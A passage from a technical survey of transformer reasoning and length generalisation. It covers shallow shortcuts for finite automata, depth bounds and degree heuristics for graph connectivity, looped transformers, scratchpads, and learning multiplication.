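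Lookup with the index at the end falls between these cases. Bit $k$ is $n + 1 - k$ places back from the end of the string, so a rule learned as "so many places back" points to the wrong bit when the length changes. A learned absolute encoding can still find bit $k$ in longer strings, but only for values of $k$ that occurred in training. Lookup experiments can therefore test two different abilities. Altabaa and colleagues lengthened their test inputs without querying any new positions, while Zhu and Chiang tested longer strings mostly on positions that the network had never had to find.

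## Finite automata: shallow solutions that break on new lengths

In lookup, the answer is already somewhere in the input, and one head has to find it. When a system changes state with every symbol, its state after 100 symbols appears nowhere in the input and can depend on all of them, in order. The simplest such system is a finite automaton, with a fixed set of states $Q$ and a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state:

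$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

The network reads the symbols $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_T$ and has to report the state after each one. For example, a ball under one of three cups in a row has three possible states. Let the input S swap the first two cups, and let R move every cup one place to the right, with the last cup going to the front. If the ball starts in place 1, the inputs S, R, R take it to places 2, 3 and 1. (Parity is an automaton with two states.)

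A recurrent network can apply $\delta$ once per symbol, so one rule works at every length. A transformer would need $T$ layers to do the same for $T$ symbols. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied *shallow solutions*, whose number of layers grows more slowly than $T$. They call these "shortcuts", but a shallow solution can be exact, giving the right state for every string of $T$ symbols.

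### Composing state changes in pairs

A shallow solution can combine state *changes* before it knows any state. A short table describes what each input does to a ball in places 1, 2 and 3. For S the table is (2, 1, 3), and for R it is (2, 3, 1). Doing one change after another gives a third table of the same size, wherever the ball happens to be. For the eight inputs S, R, R, R, R, S, S, R, three layers are enough:

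| Layer | Inputs per table | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (3, 2, 1), (3, 1, 2), (1, 3, 2), (3, 2, 1) |
| 2 | 4 | (2, 1, 3), (3, 1, 2) |
| 3 | 8 | (1, 3, 2) |

The last table sends place 1 to place 1, so a ball that starts there also ends there. Following the ball step by step gives the same result, as it moves from place 1 to places 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 1.

Every position composes its table with the one 1 place back in the first layer, 2 places back in the second and 4 places back in the third. Each position therefore ends up with the table for everything up to that point. Liu and colleagues proved that $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ layers with two heads each are enough for any automaton on $T$ inputs, so 7 layers are enough for 100 inputs. The width depends only on the number of states. The attention parameters grow with $T$, because a head has to pick out one position among more neighbours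 with similar positional encodings, so the theorem provides a different network for each length.

### Counters, memory units and walls

Many automata need even fewer layers. In 1965 Krohn and Rhodes proved that a chain of simple parts can imitate any finite automaton. Each part reads the input together with the states of the parts before it. Some parts are memory units, which hold the last value written to them. The others are indivisible systems of reversible moves. An automaton is *solvable* if all of these systems are counters that return to zero after a prime number of steps.

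One transformer layer can imitate either a counter or a memory unit. For a counter, a head averages all the inputs so far and the feed-forward block turns the total into a remainder. For a memory unit, a head attends to the most recent write. A saturated head can do both, because it averages over positions tied for the highest score and attends to a single position when there is no tie.

A walker on a circle obeys two commands, "step" and "turn around". One counter tracks whether the number of turns so far is odd, which gives the direction the walker faces. A second counter adds 1 for each step taken in one direction and subtracts 1 for each step in the other. The chain has two counters however many commands the walker gets.

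Liu and colleagues proved that a fixed number of layers is enough for every solvable automaton. However, the width of the feed-forward blocks grows enormously with the number of states, and also in proportion to $T$, because the blocks have to store the right remainder for every possible total. The attention scores also grow with position. For a memory unit with two states and 100 inputs, they rise by about 8 per position, reaching about 800 at the last one.

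The standard example of a non-solvable automaton tracks the order of five objects as they are rearranged. Barrington proved in the 1980s that this task is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems solvable by logarithmic-depth circuits with two-input gates. Constant-depth transformers with polynomial width and limited precision can only solve problems in TC0, so if one could track five objects, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

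For one family of automata, attention needs fewer layers than the general theorem's bound. Each automaton in the family tracks a walker on a line of $n$ positions with a wall at each end, where a move into a wall has no effect. Two layers are enough for every $n$. The first computes running totals of the moves as if there were no walls. The second uses these totals to find the last time the walker was at a wall, since the walker must touch a wall during any stretch in which the totals span the whole width of the line. No wall interfered after that, so the walker's position is that wall's position plus the sum of the later moves.

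### What training finds at the training length

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. Each string had 100 random symbols and a label at every position. A run used at most about five million of the more than $10^{30}$ possible strings, so a network could not succeed by memorising strings. The table gives the best accuracy per position over 20 runs, with the median in brackets.

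| Automaton | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of nine positions with walls | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Parity | 99.8 (83.0) | 100 (80.9) | 99.7 (84.9) | 100 (99.3) |
| All rearrangements of four objects | 17.6 (15.1) | 27.1 (22.9) | 72.5 (43.6) | 99.9 (97.8) |
| Even rearrangements of five objects | 23.1 (18.7) | 46.7 (30.5) | 100 (99.4) | 100 (100) |
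| All rearrangements of five objects | 11.8 (11.0) | 19.7 (16.5) | 51.8 (37.6) | 99.9 (99.1) |

For each of the 19 automata, at least one network exceeded 99% accuracy with far fewer layers than the 100 steps. Training was unstable, though, and the best run often did much better than the median run. Two-layer networks also learned to match two kinds of brackets nested up to four deep, which bears on the conjecture about saturated capacity. Transformers had struggled with such brackets in earlier experiments, but they learned them when given a label at every position.

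The theorems don't predict how many layers training needs. The group of rearrangements of four objects is solvable and the group of even rearrangements of five is not, yet the solvable task needed more layers. The theorems concern how the required number of layers grows with sequence length, and these networks were trained on only one length. Liu and colleagues add that larger automata also have more informative labels, since each label identifies one of 60 arrangements instead of one of 24.

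It is mostly unclear which solutions the networks found. In networks trained on the line with walls, some first-layer heads attended evenly to all inputs so far, and some last-layer heads attended to the latest contact with a wall, which matches the two-step construction. On the even permutations of five objects, accuracy reached 98.8% with six layers and 100% with seven. Composing 100 inputs in pairs also takes seven layers, but nobody has shown that the networks do this.

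### Failure on other lengths and other inputs

A shallow solution can be exact, so the theorems don't imply that it must break on longer strings. Liu and colleagues tested whether the solutions that training finds do break, using networks trained on 40-symbol strings. On parity and nested brackets, the networks' accuracy fell sharply on strings longer than 40, while an LSTM stayed at 100% up to the longest test length, 128.

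The transformers also failed at the training length when the mix of symbols changed. For parity, half of the training bits were ones on average. Accuracy dropped as the share of ones in the test strings moved away from one half, while the LSTM again made no errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformers count the ones and then look up whether the count is odd, so they fail at counts that were rare in training. Consistent with this, accuracy was lowest for unusual counts. If 90% of the bits are ones, a 40-bit string has 36 ones on average, and only about one training string in ten million has that many.

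A recurrent network doesn't have this problem, because its memory only ever holds one of the automaton's states, all of which appear constantly during training. A counting solution depends on a number that isn't part of the task's definition and grows with the input. Pairwise composition would avoid this, since its tables come from the same finite set at every length, but it needs more layers and sharper attention as the input grows.

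Positional encoding accounts for part of the failure. Adding a random shift to all positions during training greatly improved accuracy on longer strings but didn't make it perfect. Removing the positional encoding also helped.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) identifies which automata transformers should be able to extend to longer inputs. It uses C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting earlier positions, which earlier work had linked to length generalisation. The paper gives an algorithm that decides whether a C-RASP program exists for a given automaton. Such programs exist for nested brackets of limited depth, but not for memory units or modular counters. These are exactly the components that make constant depth possible in the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, so transformers should fail to extend them to longer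 inputs.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 125 automata, training transformers without positional encoding on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 500. If a C-RASP program existed for the automaton, the networks stayed close to perfect far beyond the training length. Otherwise, they usually failed soon after 50 symbols. The plots show the best run of the configuration that did best on the longest strings, which overstates how reliably the networks succeed but makes the failures more convincing.

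### How much data each architecture needs

Perhaps none of this matters in practice if the training data include every length that the network will be given. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured how much training data that would take. They compared a six-layer transformer with a one-layer LSTM and another recurrent design, mainly on adding a list of numbers modulo $m$. In more than 200,000 training runs, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs (three learning rates and five random starts) solved new strings of the same lengths.

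With $m = 5$ and the running total as a label at every position, the LSTM needed 153 training strings for lengths up to 5 and 47 for lengths up to 30. Longer strings contain more labelled steps, and each step is an example of the same rule. The transformer needed 671 strings for lengths up to 5 and about two million for lengths up to 20. For lengths up to 30, it failed even with the largest training set.

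These experiments also include the missing comparison between kinds of labels for parity, which small transformers had failed to learn from one label per string. With only the final answer as a label, the transformer needed 549 strings to learn lengths up to 10 and never learned lengths up to 20. With a label at every position, it needed 313 strings for lengths up to 10 and about 2,000 for lengths up to 20. So denser labels explain much of the difference between the reported successes and failures at the training lengths.

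If a network learns a single rule for all lengths, learning the lengths together should be cheaper than learning them one by one. Ebrahimi and colleagues express this as a *sharing factor*

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

where $N_n$ is the number of strings needed to learn length $n$ alone and $N_{\text{joint}}$ the number needed for all lengths from 2 to $L$ at once. For the recurrent networks, $\kappa$ was far above 1 when they had a label at every position or only the final answer. For the transformer it was about 1 or lower in every format, which suggests that it learns a separate solution for each length. The results for rearranging five objects followed the same pattern.

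The lowest factor, 0.28, came from the format that suited the transformer best, in which it first reads all the numbers and then writes out the running totals. In this format it needed only 33 strings to learn length 5 and 30 to learn length 10, but about 1,100 to learn lengths 2 to 10 together. The reason may be positional. To write the next total, the network has to find the input number that is one list length back, and this distance varies from string to string unless all the lists are equally long.

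Networks with a low sharing factor also failed on longer strings. At twice the training length, the transformer scored at most 0.04 in every setting, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The LSTM scored at least 0.98 for every $m$ up to 100 when it had a label at every position and training mixed the lengths evenly. It lost this advantage when it had to write its totals after reading the whole list, scoring near chance because it had to remember every number.

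### Layers that share their weights

A transformer can repeat one rule if all its layers share the same parameters. Google's 2018 language model BERT has separate parameters for each layer, while its 2019 variant ALBERT applies one layer repeatedly. In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) trained both designs from scratch on chains of variables. Each variable is the result of a simple operation on the previous one, and the network receives the links in shuffled order.

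After training on chains of four, both BERT and ALBERT had learned the fourth variable perfectly. On the fifth and sixth, BERT was at chance and ALBERT did much better. BERT could learn chains of four with only two layers if it had enough heads, so it must have used a shallow solution. ALBERT needed at least four layers for the fourth variable and six for nearly perfect accuracy on the fifth, as we would expect if each pass through the layer handles about one link. However, going from four links to six is a very short extension, and the standard 12-layer ALBERT has more than enough passes for it.

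*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports tests on much longer inputs for the rearrangement of five objects, where a string counts as solved only if everything is right. A looped transformer that ran once per symbol solved 68.2% of strings of length 40, which was within its training range, but none of length 1,000. An LSTM solved 99.9% at length 40 and 85.8% at length 1,000. Transformers with two or six separate layers solved at most 14.4% even at length 40. Sharing weights helped the network fit the task but did not produce a rule that works at every length. One likely obstacle is that each pass still has to find the next symbol among all the others, which gets harder as the input grows.

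### Adding a scratchpad and taking it away

A scratchpad lets the network repeat the same step for each input and easily keep track of its position. Liu and colleagues placed each state directly after the input that produced it, so at test time the network alternated between reading an input and writing the next state. They also added a recency bias, which lowers attention scores with distance, so that the network would rely on the latest state and input. With both changes, the transformers trained at length 40 made no errors on strings of up to 128 symbols or on unusual mixes of bits.

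The scratchpad and the recency bias were both necessary. A scratchpad without a recency bias did not improve length generalisation, because the network could still count the inputs instead of using the written states. The layout matters for the same reason. Ebrahimi and colleagues put all the running totals after the input, without a recency bias, and their transformers did not generalise to longer inputs. Using a scratchpad is also slower than a shallow solution, because the network runs once per symbol.

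The proof by Huang and colleagues discussed under parity also covers the rearrangement of objects. With five or more objects, no constant-depth transformer can solve this task in one pass unless TC0 equals NC1, but their trained one-layer network solves it using a scratchpad. For this task, the learned steps do not work far beyond the training length, but the network can extend its range by training on its own solutions. In each round, it labels chains of rearrangements of the longest length it can handle, trains on them, and can then solve chains twice as long. In experiments with five objects, several rounds brought the network close to its performance on an easier task, counting modulo 6.

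A scratchpad can also be a temporary aid. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained four-layer transformers to write out every state over 15 to 25 steps, then removed the written states from the training data one at a time until only the final answer was left. Training directly on the final answer failed, as in the other results for sparse labels, but the gradual method often succeeded, sometimes even with a single layer. For a given number of parameters, wide networks succeeded more often than deep ones, and networks with 25 layers did badly. The networks had apparently found a shallow solution rather than moving the written steps into successive layers.

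The shallow solution was again less robust. Networks that still wrote out their states did almost as well on inputs with unusual totals as on ordinary ones, but accuracy on the unusual inputs fell as the written states disappeared. Counting modulo 11 or 13 was also harder to learn in this way than counting modulo 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that counters can be narrower if their size splits into factors. Counting modulo 15 is the same as counting modulo 3 and modulo 5 side by side, while 11 and 13 do not split. But 16 does not split like this either, since all its prime factors are 2, so the theorem can't be the whole explanation.

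## Graph connectivity: depth limits and the choice of training data

A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them. Unlike the symbols an automaton reads, these links don't come in the order in which they are used, so a network deciding whether a path joins two nodes has to find the relevant links as well as follow them. It again has only a few layers, and the path may be long.

### Powers of the adjacency matrix

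The *adjacency matrix* $A$ has one row and one column for each node. Entry $(i,j)$ is 1 if a link joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. It helps to put 1s on the diagonal too, as if every node had a link to itself. For a chain of four nodes,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}2&2&1&0\\2&3&2&1\\1&2&3&2\\0&1&2&2\end{pmatrix},\quad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix}4&5&3&1\\5&7&6&3\\3&6&7&5\\1&3&5&4\end{pmatrix}$$

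Entry $(i,j)$ of $A^2$ counts the two-step walks from $i$ to $j$, where a step may stay in place. The top right corner of $A^2$ is 0 because the ends of the chain are three links apart. In $A^3$ it is 1, because exactly one three-step walk joins them. If no path joins two nodes, their entry is 0 in every power. A high enough power therefore has positive entries exactly where a path exists. The power needed depends on the *diameter*, which here means the largest distance between two nodes that a path joins.

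### Each layer triples the reach

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, showed that attention can raise this matrix to the third power in a single layer. They gave the network one token per node, containing that node's row of $A$, and studied a simplified design called the *disentangled transformer*. It has no feed-forward blocks, and each layer appends its output to the node's vector instead of adding it. In place of softmax, it sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of nodes $n$. If $h$ is the matrix of all node vectors and $W$ holds the layer's weights, the attention output is

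$$\tfrac{1}{n}\,\text{ReLU}(h\,W\,h^\top)\,h$$

where ReLU is the function $\max(0, x)$. The matrix $h$ appears three times, which is where the third power comes from. Suppose that $W$ is the identity matrix and each vector records which nodes lie within $m$ links. Nodes $i$ and $k$ then get a positive score only if their records overlap, so they are at most $2m$ links apart. Node $i$ collects the record of $k$, which extends up to $m$ links further, and its own reach becomes $3m$. The reach is 1 link at the start, 3 after one layer, 9 after two and $3^L$ after $L$ layers.

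A two-layer network can detect connections up to 9 links long, so the longest chain it can handle has 10 nodes. In a chain of 12 nodes, it misses the three pairs, out of 66, that are 10 or 11 links apart.

Ye and colleagues also proved that no other nonnegative weights do better on all graphs. Some weights would give the far ends of the long chain a positive score, but only by also connecting nodes that no path joins. If any layer makes such a false connection, later layers cannot cancel it, since nothing in the network is negative. The error needs only a limited number of nodes, so the network is also wrong on a graph that contains those nodes plus a separate chain of diameter $3^L + 1$. If no layer makes a false connection, the distance over which information spreads grows by at most a factor of three per layer, and the network misses the connection between the ends of that chain. For two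 layers, the proof needs graphs of at least 23 nodes.

Ye and colleagues call $3^L$ the network's *capacity*. Trained networks matched it closely. Two-layer networks on 24 nodes reached at least 99% accuracy on pairs up to 9 links apart, and three-layer networks on 64 nodes did so on pairs up to 27 links apart. Both were unreliable at longer distances.

### A heuristic based on node degrees

Capacity doesn't explain every failure. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers, standard except for a change to the softmax discussed below, on random graphs of 20 nodes in which each possible link existed with probability 0.08. They counted a graph as solved only if the network correctly predicted whether each pair of nodes was connected. After training on a billion of the more than $10^{57}$ possible graphs, the networks solved almost all new random graphs. But they solved almost no graphs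 made of two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate *cliques* of ten (groups in which every node links to every other). Two layers are enough for the chains, which have a diameter of 9.

Renumbering the nodes does not change which ones are connected by a path. If the weights have the same symmetry, each block of $W$ is a weighted sum of two matrices, the identity $I$ and the matrix $J$ whose entries are all 1. The $I$ part implements the path-finding algorithm by comparing which nodes two records share. The $J$ part multiplies the totals of the two records. In the first layer, a total is the node's *degree* (its number of links) plus one, so two nodes with many links get a high score whether or not a path connects them.

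This heuristic is often right on random graphs, where most nodes with many edges belong to the same large component. But on two cliques of ten nodes, every row of $A$ adds up to 10, so every pair gets a score of 100, including the 100 pairs whose nodes are in different cliques.

Let $\varphi$ be the probability that the network gives to "connected" for some pair. Up to a common factor, the loss pushes the output for a disconnected pair down with a force of 1 and the output for a connected pair up with a force of

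$$\frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi}$$

which is 9 at $\varphi = 0.1$ and only 0.01 at $\varphi = 0.99$. Early in training, most connected pairs have a low $\varphi$, so the upward push dominates and both parts of the weights grow. After that, the training graphs decide the outcome:

- In a graph within capacity, the $I$ part can reach every connected pair, and the upward push fades. If the graph has several components, the $J$ part still connects nodes across them, and the constant penalty for this shrinks it towards zero.
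- In a connected graph beyond capacity, the $I$ part gives the distant pairs an output of zero however large it grows. The upward push on them stays strong, only the $J$ part can respond to it, and there are no disconnected pairs to penalise it.

The theorem assumes that the penalty outweighs the upward push on average, rather than deriving this from the mix of graphs. It also assumes nonnegative weights of the symmetric form, but networks trained without these restrictions ended up close to that form.

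### Choosing the training graphs

This suggests removing the graphs beyond capacity from the training data. Ye and colleagues first tried this on one-layer disentangled transformers, whose capacity is 3, with random graphs of eight nodes. With unrestricted data, the $I$ and $J$ parts of the weights both grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 steps, and then the $J$ part shrank but did not disappear. With only graphs of diameter up to 3, the $I$ part made up nearly all of the weights. Two-layer transformers, which had failed on separate chains and cliques, also generalised to them when trained only on graphs of diameter up to 9. Including a small share of graphs beyond capacity did no harm.

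Training also fails when the data are too easy. One-layer networks trained only on graphs of diameter up to 2 solved test chains of length 2 but not of length 3, although their capacity is 3. Networks trained on diameters up to 4 did poorly on both, and a limit of exactly 3 worked best.

Ye and colleagues also trained transformers with more layers, and these failed on the chains and cliques as well. Graphs beyond capacity cannot be the cause, because three layers have a capacity of 27 and a graph of 20 nodes has a diameter of at most 19. The theory probably still explains the failure, because these networks are never trained on a graph at their capacity, so nothing forces them to learn the full reach of each layer.

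### The globality barrier

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, had already found a degree heuristic in a different setting. They trained a transformer to tell whether a path led from one node to another in random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 one-way links, and it reached about 80% accuracy. A rule that answers "not connected" if the start has no outgoing link or the goal has no incoming one, and "connected" otherwise, would score about 82%. Nearly all of the network's "not connected" answers fitted this rule. On graphs made only of cycles, where node degrees don't help, the network always answered "connected".

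Their *cycle task* removes such clues. The graph has $2n$ nodes and is either one cycle, with the two queried nodes at opposite points, or two cycles of $n$ nodes, with one queried node in each. Every node has degree 2 in both cases. For $n = 3$, the graph is a hexagon or two triangles. Any two links have the same distribution in both cases, but three links can form a triangle only in the second. In general, any $n - 1$ links have the same distribution in both cases, so a network has to combine at least $n$ links to do better than guessing.

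The *globality degree* turns this into a number for any task. It is the smallest $k$ for which some set $S$ of $k$ input positions satisfies

$$I\big(X[S],\, \hat P_X;\; Y\big) \ge n^{-c}$$

for some constant $c$. Here $X[S]$ is the content of those positions, $\hat P_X$ is the histogram (how often each token occurs in the input), $Y$ is the answer, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much the first two reveal about the third. Returning the first bit has a globality degree of 1, the parity of $k$ particular bits has $k$ if $k$ is at most half the input, and the cycle task has at least $n$.

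Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer of polynomial size, starting from random parameters, can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. They proved the "only if" direction for a variant of the cycle task with one cycle or three. The proof uses a large family of almost uncorrelated targets, as does the argument for the parity of an unknown subset of bits. In experiments with models of 10, 25 and 85 million parameters, training time rose roughly exponentially with $n$. The smallest model failed for $n \ge 7$ after 100,000 training steps, each on 512 new graphs.

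A cycle of 14 nodes has a diameter of only 7, so two layers would be enough to express the solution if the network received rows of the adjacency matrix. Depth is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle. Training lacks an initial signal to learn from. When Abbe and colleagues trained the network on a mix of cycle tasks of sizes 2 to 7, it began to beat guessing on size 7 within 30,000 steps.

This remedy adds easy graphs, while the remedy for the degree heuristic removes hard ones, but the two don't conflict. The 20-node networks were trained on a label for every pair of nodes, including directly linked pairs, so they already had easy cases to learn first. A label at every position does much the same for parity.

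### Scratchpads for following a path

A scratchpad can lower the globality degree if each written step depends on only a few earlier tokens. For the cycle task, the network can start at one queried node and write down each next node until it reaches the other queried node or returns to the start. With this scratchpad, the globality degree is 3, and transformers learned the task easily. A scratchpad without training labels for its steps does not remove the barrier, according to a theorem that extends the proof above.

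Writing out the path still did not let the network follow paths longer than those it had trained on. Abbe and colleagues trained on graphs with 24 nodes where the path had 6 steps and tested on graphs of the same size where it had 12. The network fitted its training data quickly but failed the test. Their *inductive scratchpad* fixes this by hiding all older steps from the attention heads and renumbering the positions, so that each step depends only on the question and the previous step, and every step looks like the first. The network then learned a single rule and could follow the longer paths. On parity, a similar scratchpad worked on 50 to 55 bits after training on up to 30, but it needed random gaps between the input bits.

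The general conjecture remains unproved in both directions. Amiri and colleagues point out that it classes the parity of all the bits as learnable, because the histogram alone gives the answer and the globality degree is therefore low, whereas theories based on sensitivity class it as hard. Abbe and colleagues expect that some transformer could average the bits and memorise the right answer for each of the $n+1$ possible counts. Some networks in the parity experiments fitted 25-bit strings, which suggests that this can happen at short lengths, though not reliably. Amiri and colleagues also note that the argument needs bidirectional attention, at least over the input, whereas most language models use a causal mask.

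### More layers, or the same layer in a loop

Under standard complexity assumptions, no fixed number of layers can decide connectivity for graphs of every size, but the number needed grows slowly. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, constructed a transformer that decides connectivity for any graph with $n$ nodes in $18 + 2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ layers, or 38 layers for a thousand nodes and 58 for a million. *Rotate the Loop* (2026) reports that, in experiments, training also needs roughly logarithmic depth, and that the layers can all share the same weights.

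Sharing weights lets a network run more loops on harder graphs than it did in training. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, worked out how far this goes for a single attention layer without softmax. Each loop triples the reach, as in the disentangled transformer. After $t$ loops, the network's output is

$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\,\big(P^{3^t} - E\big)$$

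where $P$ is a version of the adjacency matrix whose rows add up to 1, and $E$ is a matrix with the same value everywhere. The only thing that training determines is $\gamma$. If $\gamma = 1$, the network computes exact powers of $P$ and more loops never hurt. But the powers are still slightly off after the $K$ loops used in training, and training reduces this error by making $\gamma$ a little smaller than 1. Each further loop then mixes in more of $E$, which ignores the links altogether and treats every pair alike.

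In their illustration, Yang and colleagues trained with three loops on eight separate chains of 4 nodes and tested on two chains of 16. Six loops solved the test graph completely. Too few loops missed connected pairs, and too many joined the two chains. Their formulas give the following factors in front of the part that depends on the graph:

| Loops | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
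| Factor | 0.9998 | 0.994 | 0.946 | 0.605 | 0.222 |

For these chains, nodes in different chains start to count as connected once the factor falls below 1/3. The formulas guarantee the right answer from 6 to 10 loops. The range has an upper limit because a tiny error in $\gamma$ grows with the number of loops, just as the error in a lookup head grows with position.

Training with more loops makes $\gamma$ more accurate and widens the range, but makes training harder. From a starting value of 0.96, the factor is about 0.2 after four loops and 0.0000004 after six, so the gradient almost vanishes at six loops. In the experiments, networks with up to four training loops reached the best solution from this start, while those with six or eight stayed near their initial loss. Starting at 0.999 made six and eight loops trainable, although a network with that starting value is already quite good before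 training.

Looping therefore removes the fixed limit on reach but requires choosing the number of loops. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) distinguishes designs that tie this number to the input length from designs that draw it at random during training and set it separately at test time. Input length is a poor predictor of how many loops connectivity needs, since a clique and a chain with the same number of nodes need very different numbers.

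### How far this carries over to standard transformers

The proofs of the $3^L$ capacity rely on exact zeros. ReLU gives a score of exactly zero to any two nodes that no path joins, so they exchange no information, and a positive output means "connected". Softmax weights are never zero, so after one layer every node's vector contains a trace of every other node. As in the maximum task, keeping these traces below a threshold requires score gaps that grow like $\ln n$, so with bounded scores saturation would help only up to some graph size.

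The "standard" transformers of Ye and colleagues do not test this, because they use normalised ReLU scores in place of softmax and receive each node's complete row of links as one token. A language model usually reads links one at a time. The "standard" models do have layer normalisation, feed-forward blocks and ordinary vector addition, and two-layer versions also reach a limit at 9 links.

The best evidence for softmax comes from Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. They trained six-layer GPT-2-style networks, without a causal mask, on lists of one-way links in random order. The network had to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal. By tracing which attention weights affected the answer, they found that the network stores, for each node, the set of nodes reachable from it, and that each layer merges these sets. The reach grows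 exponentially with depth, as in the simplified models, but the result does not show that the factor is three.

The training data mattered here too, because random graphs rarely require a search of more than one or two steps, and networks trained on them did badly on longer searches. Networks trained on graphs designed to make heuristics useless, with all search lengths equally common, were nearly perfect. However, a network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also do searches of 13 and 14 steps but nothing longer, although merging sets over six layers should allow longer searches. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters did not help. The task was easier when the networks wrote out the search, but they still struggled on larger graphs.

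More parameters do help when the graph is fixed and has a simple shape. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained four-layer transformers on pairs of nodes from a single graph, without showing them the whole graph. In a grid whose links all point up or to the right, a path leads from one node to another exactly when neither coordinate decreases, so the network only has to learn each node's coordinates. Larger models learned this better. A graph made of many separate chains has no such simple coordinates. There, longer chains improved learning because they provide more nodes to learn from, but larger models brought no comparable gain.

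## Addition and multiplication: what standard training misses

Adding or multiplying long numbers requires no graph search, because the positions of the digits to combine are always known. Both tasks can also be done at a fixed depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) lists addition, multiplication and summing a long list of numbers among the problems in TC⁰. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) proves that producing all the intermediate steps of a long multiplication is also in TC⁰, so fixed-depth threshold circuits can compute every partial product, running total and carry at the same time.

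Small transformers still fail at both addition and multiplication under ordinary training. Gradient descent may stall before it reaches a solution, the positional encoding may not indicate which digits to combine, or the network may need intermediate results that it cannot compute in one pass. Experiments that change one of these factors at a time point to different causes for different tasks.

### Carries and running sums

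In a sum of two decimal numbers, a place sends a carry to the next one if its digits add up to 10 or more, and sends none if they add up to 8 or less. If they add up to exactly 9, it sends a carry only if it receives one. A carry can therefore travel the whole length of a number. For example, 49,999 + 50,000 is 99,999, but 49,999 + 50,001 is 100,000, so changing the last digit of one input changes every digit of the answer.

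One attention head can still find the carry in a single step, by attending to the nearest lower place whose digits do not add up to 9. This is the memory unit from the automata constructions. But random training examples rarely contain long carry chains. A place passes a carry on only when its digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so five given places in a row all do so in one sum out of 100,000. In binary addition, which Altabaa and colleagues also tested, half of the places pass a carry on.

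Multiplication has larger carries and more to add up. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, describe it with one running sum per place. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at 0. Then

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat c_k / 10 \rfloor$$

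where $c_k$ is the answer digit, $r_k$ is the carry out of place $k$, and $r_{-1} = 0$. For 47 × 86 = 4,042 the steps are:

| Place | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7×6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 7×8 + 4×6 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4×8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When both numbers have four digits, the answer digit at place 3 depends directly on four digit products and, through the carries, on six more. If a network leaves out one of the four but adds up everything else correctly, it gets the digit right only when the missing product ends in 0, which happens for 27% of random digit pairs. A nearly complete calculation lowers the loss only a little, though a network computing parity does even worse if it ignores a single bit, because it can then only guess.

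### Two layers are enough, but standard training stalls

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made multiplication a well-known example of what language models get wrong. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products, and it became nearly perfect on the problem sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when it wrote out its steps. They concluded that the models match fragments of calculations from training, and argued that transformers could be inherently limited on such tasks. Later work has confirmed that ordinary training generalises badly, but small transformers have since learned multiplication, which counts against an inherent limit.

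Bai and colleagues trained a network with two layers of four heads from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, written with the lowest digit first. It got about 1% of the products right on both the training data and new problems, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. A network with 12 layers of eight heads did no better.

The same two-layer design reached 100% with *implicit chain of thought*, which gradually removes the written steps from the training data, as in the experiments on automata. For 12 × 34, the training data at first includes the steps 48 + 360 (408) between the question and the answer. After each pass through the data, Bai and colleagues deleted eight more tokens from the start of these steps. An earlier method with the same aim, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), reached 96% on five-digit numbers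 with GPT-2 Medium but only 10% with the shallower GPT-2 Small. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), which introduced the gradual removal, reports at least 95% accuracy with GPT-2 Small on every multiplication task tested, which suggests that the smaller model's depth was not the obstacle.

Bai and colleagues then examined how the successful two-layer network multiplies. In the first layer, a head typically attends to one digit from each number, and its output is a weighted sum

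$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j$$

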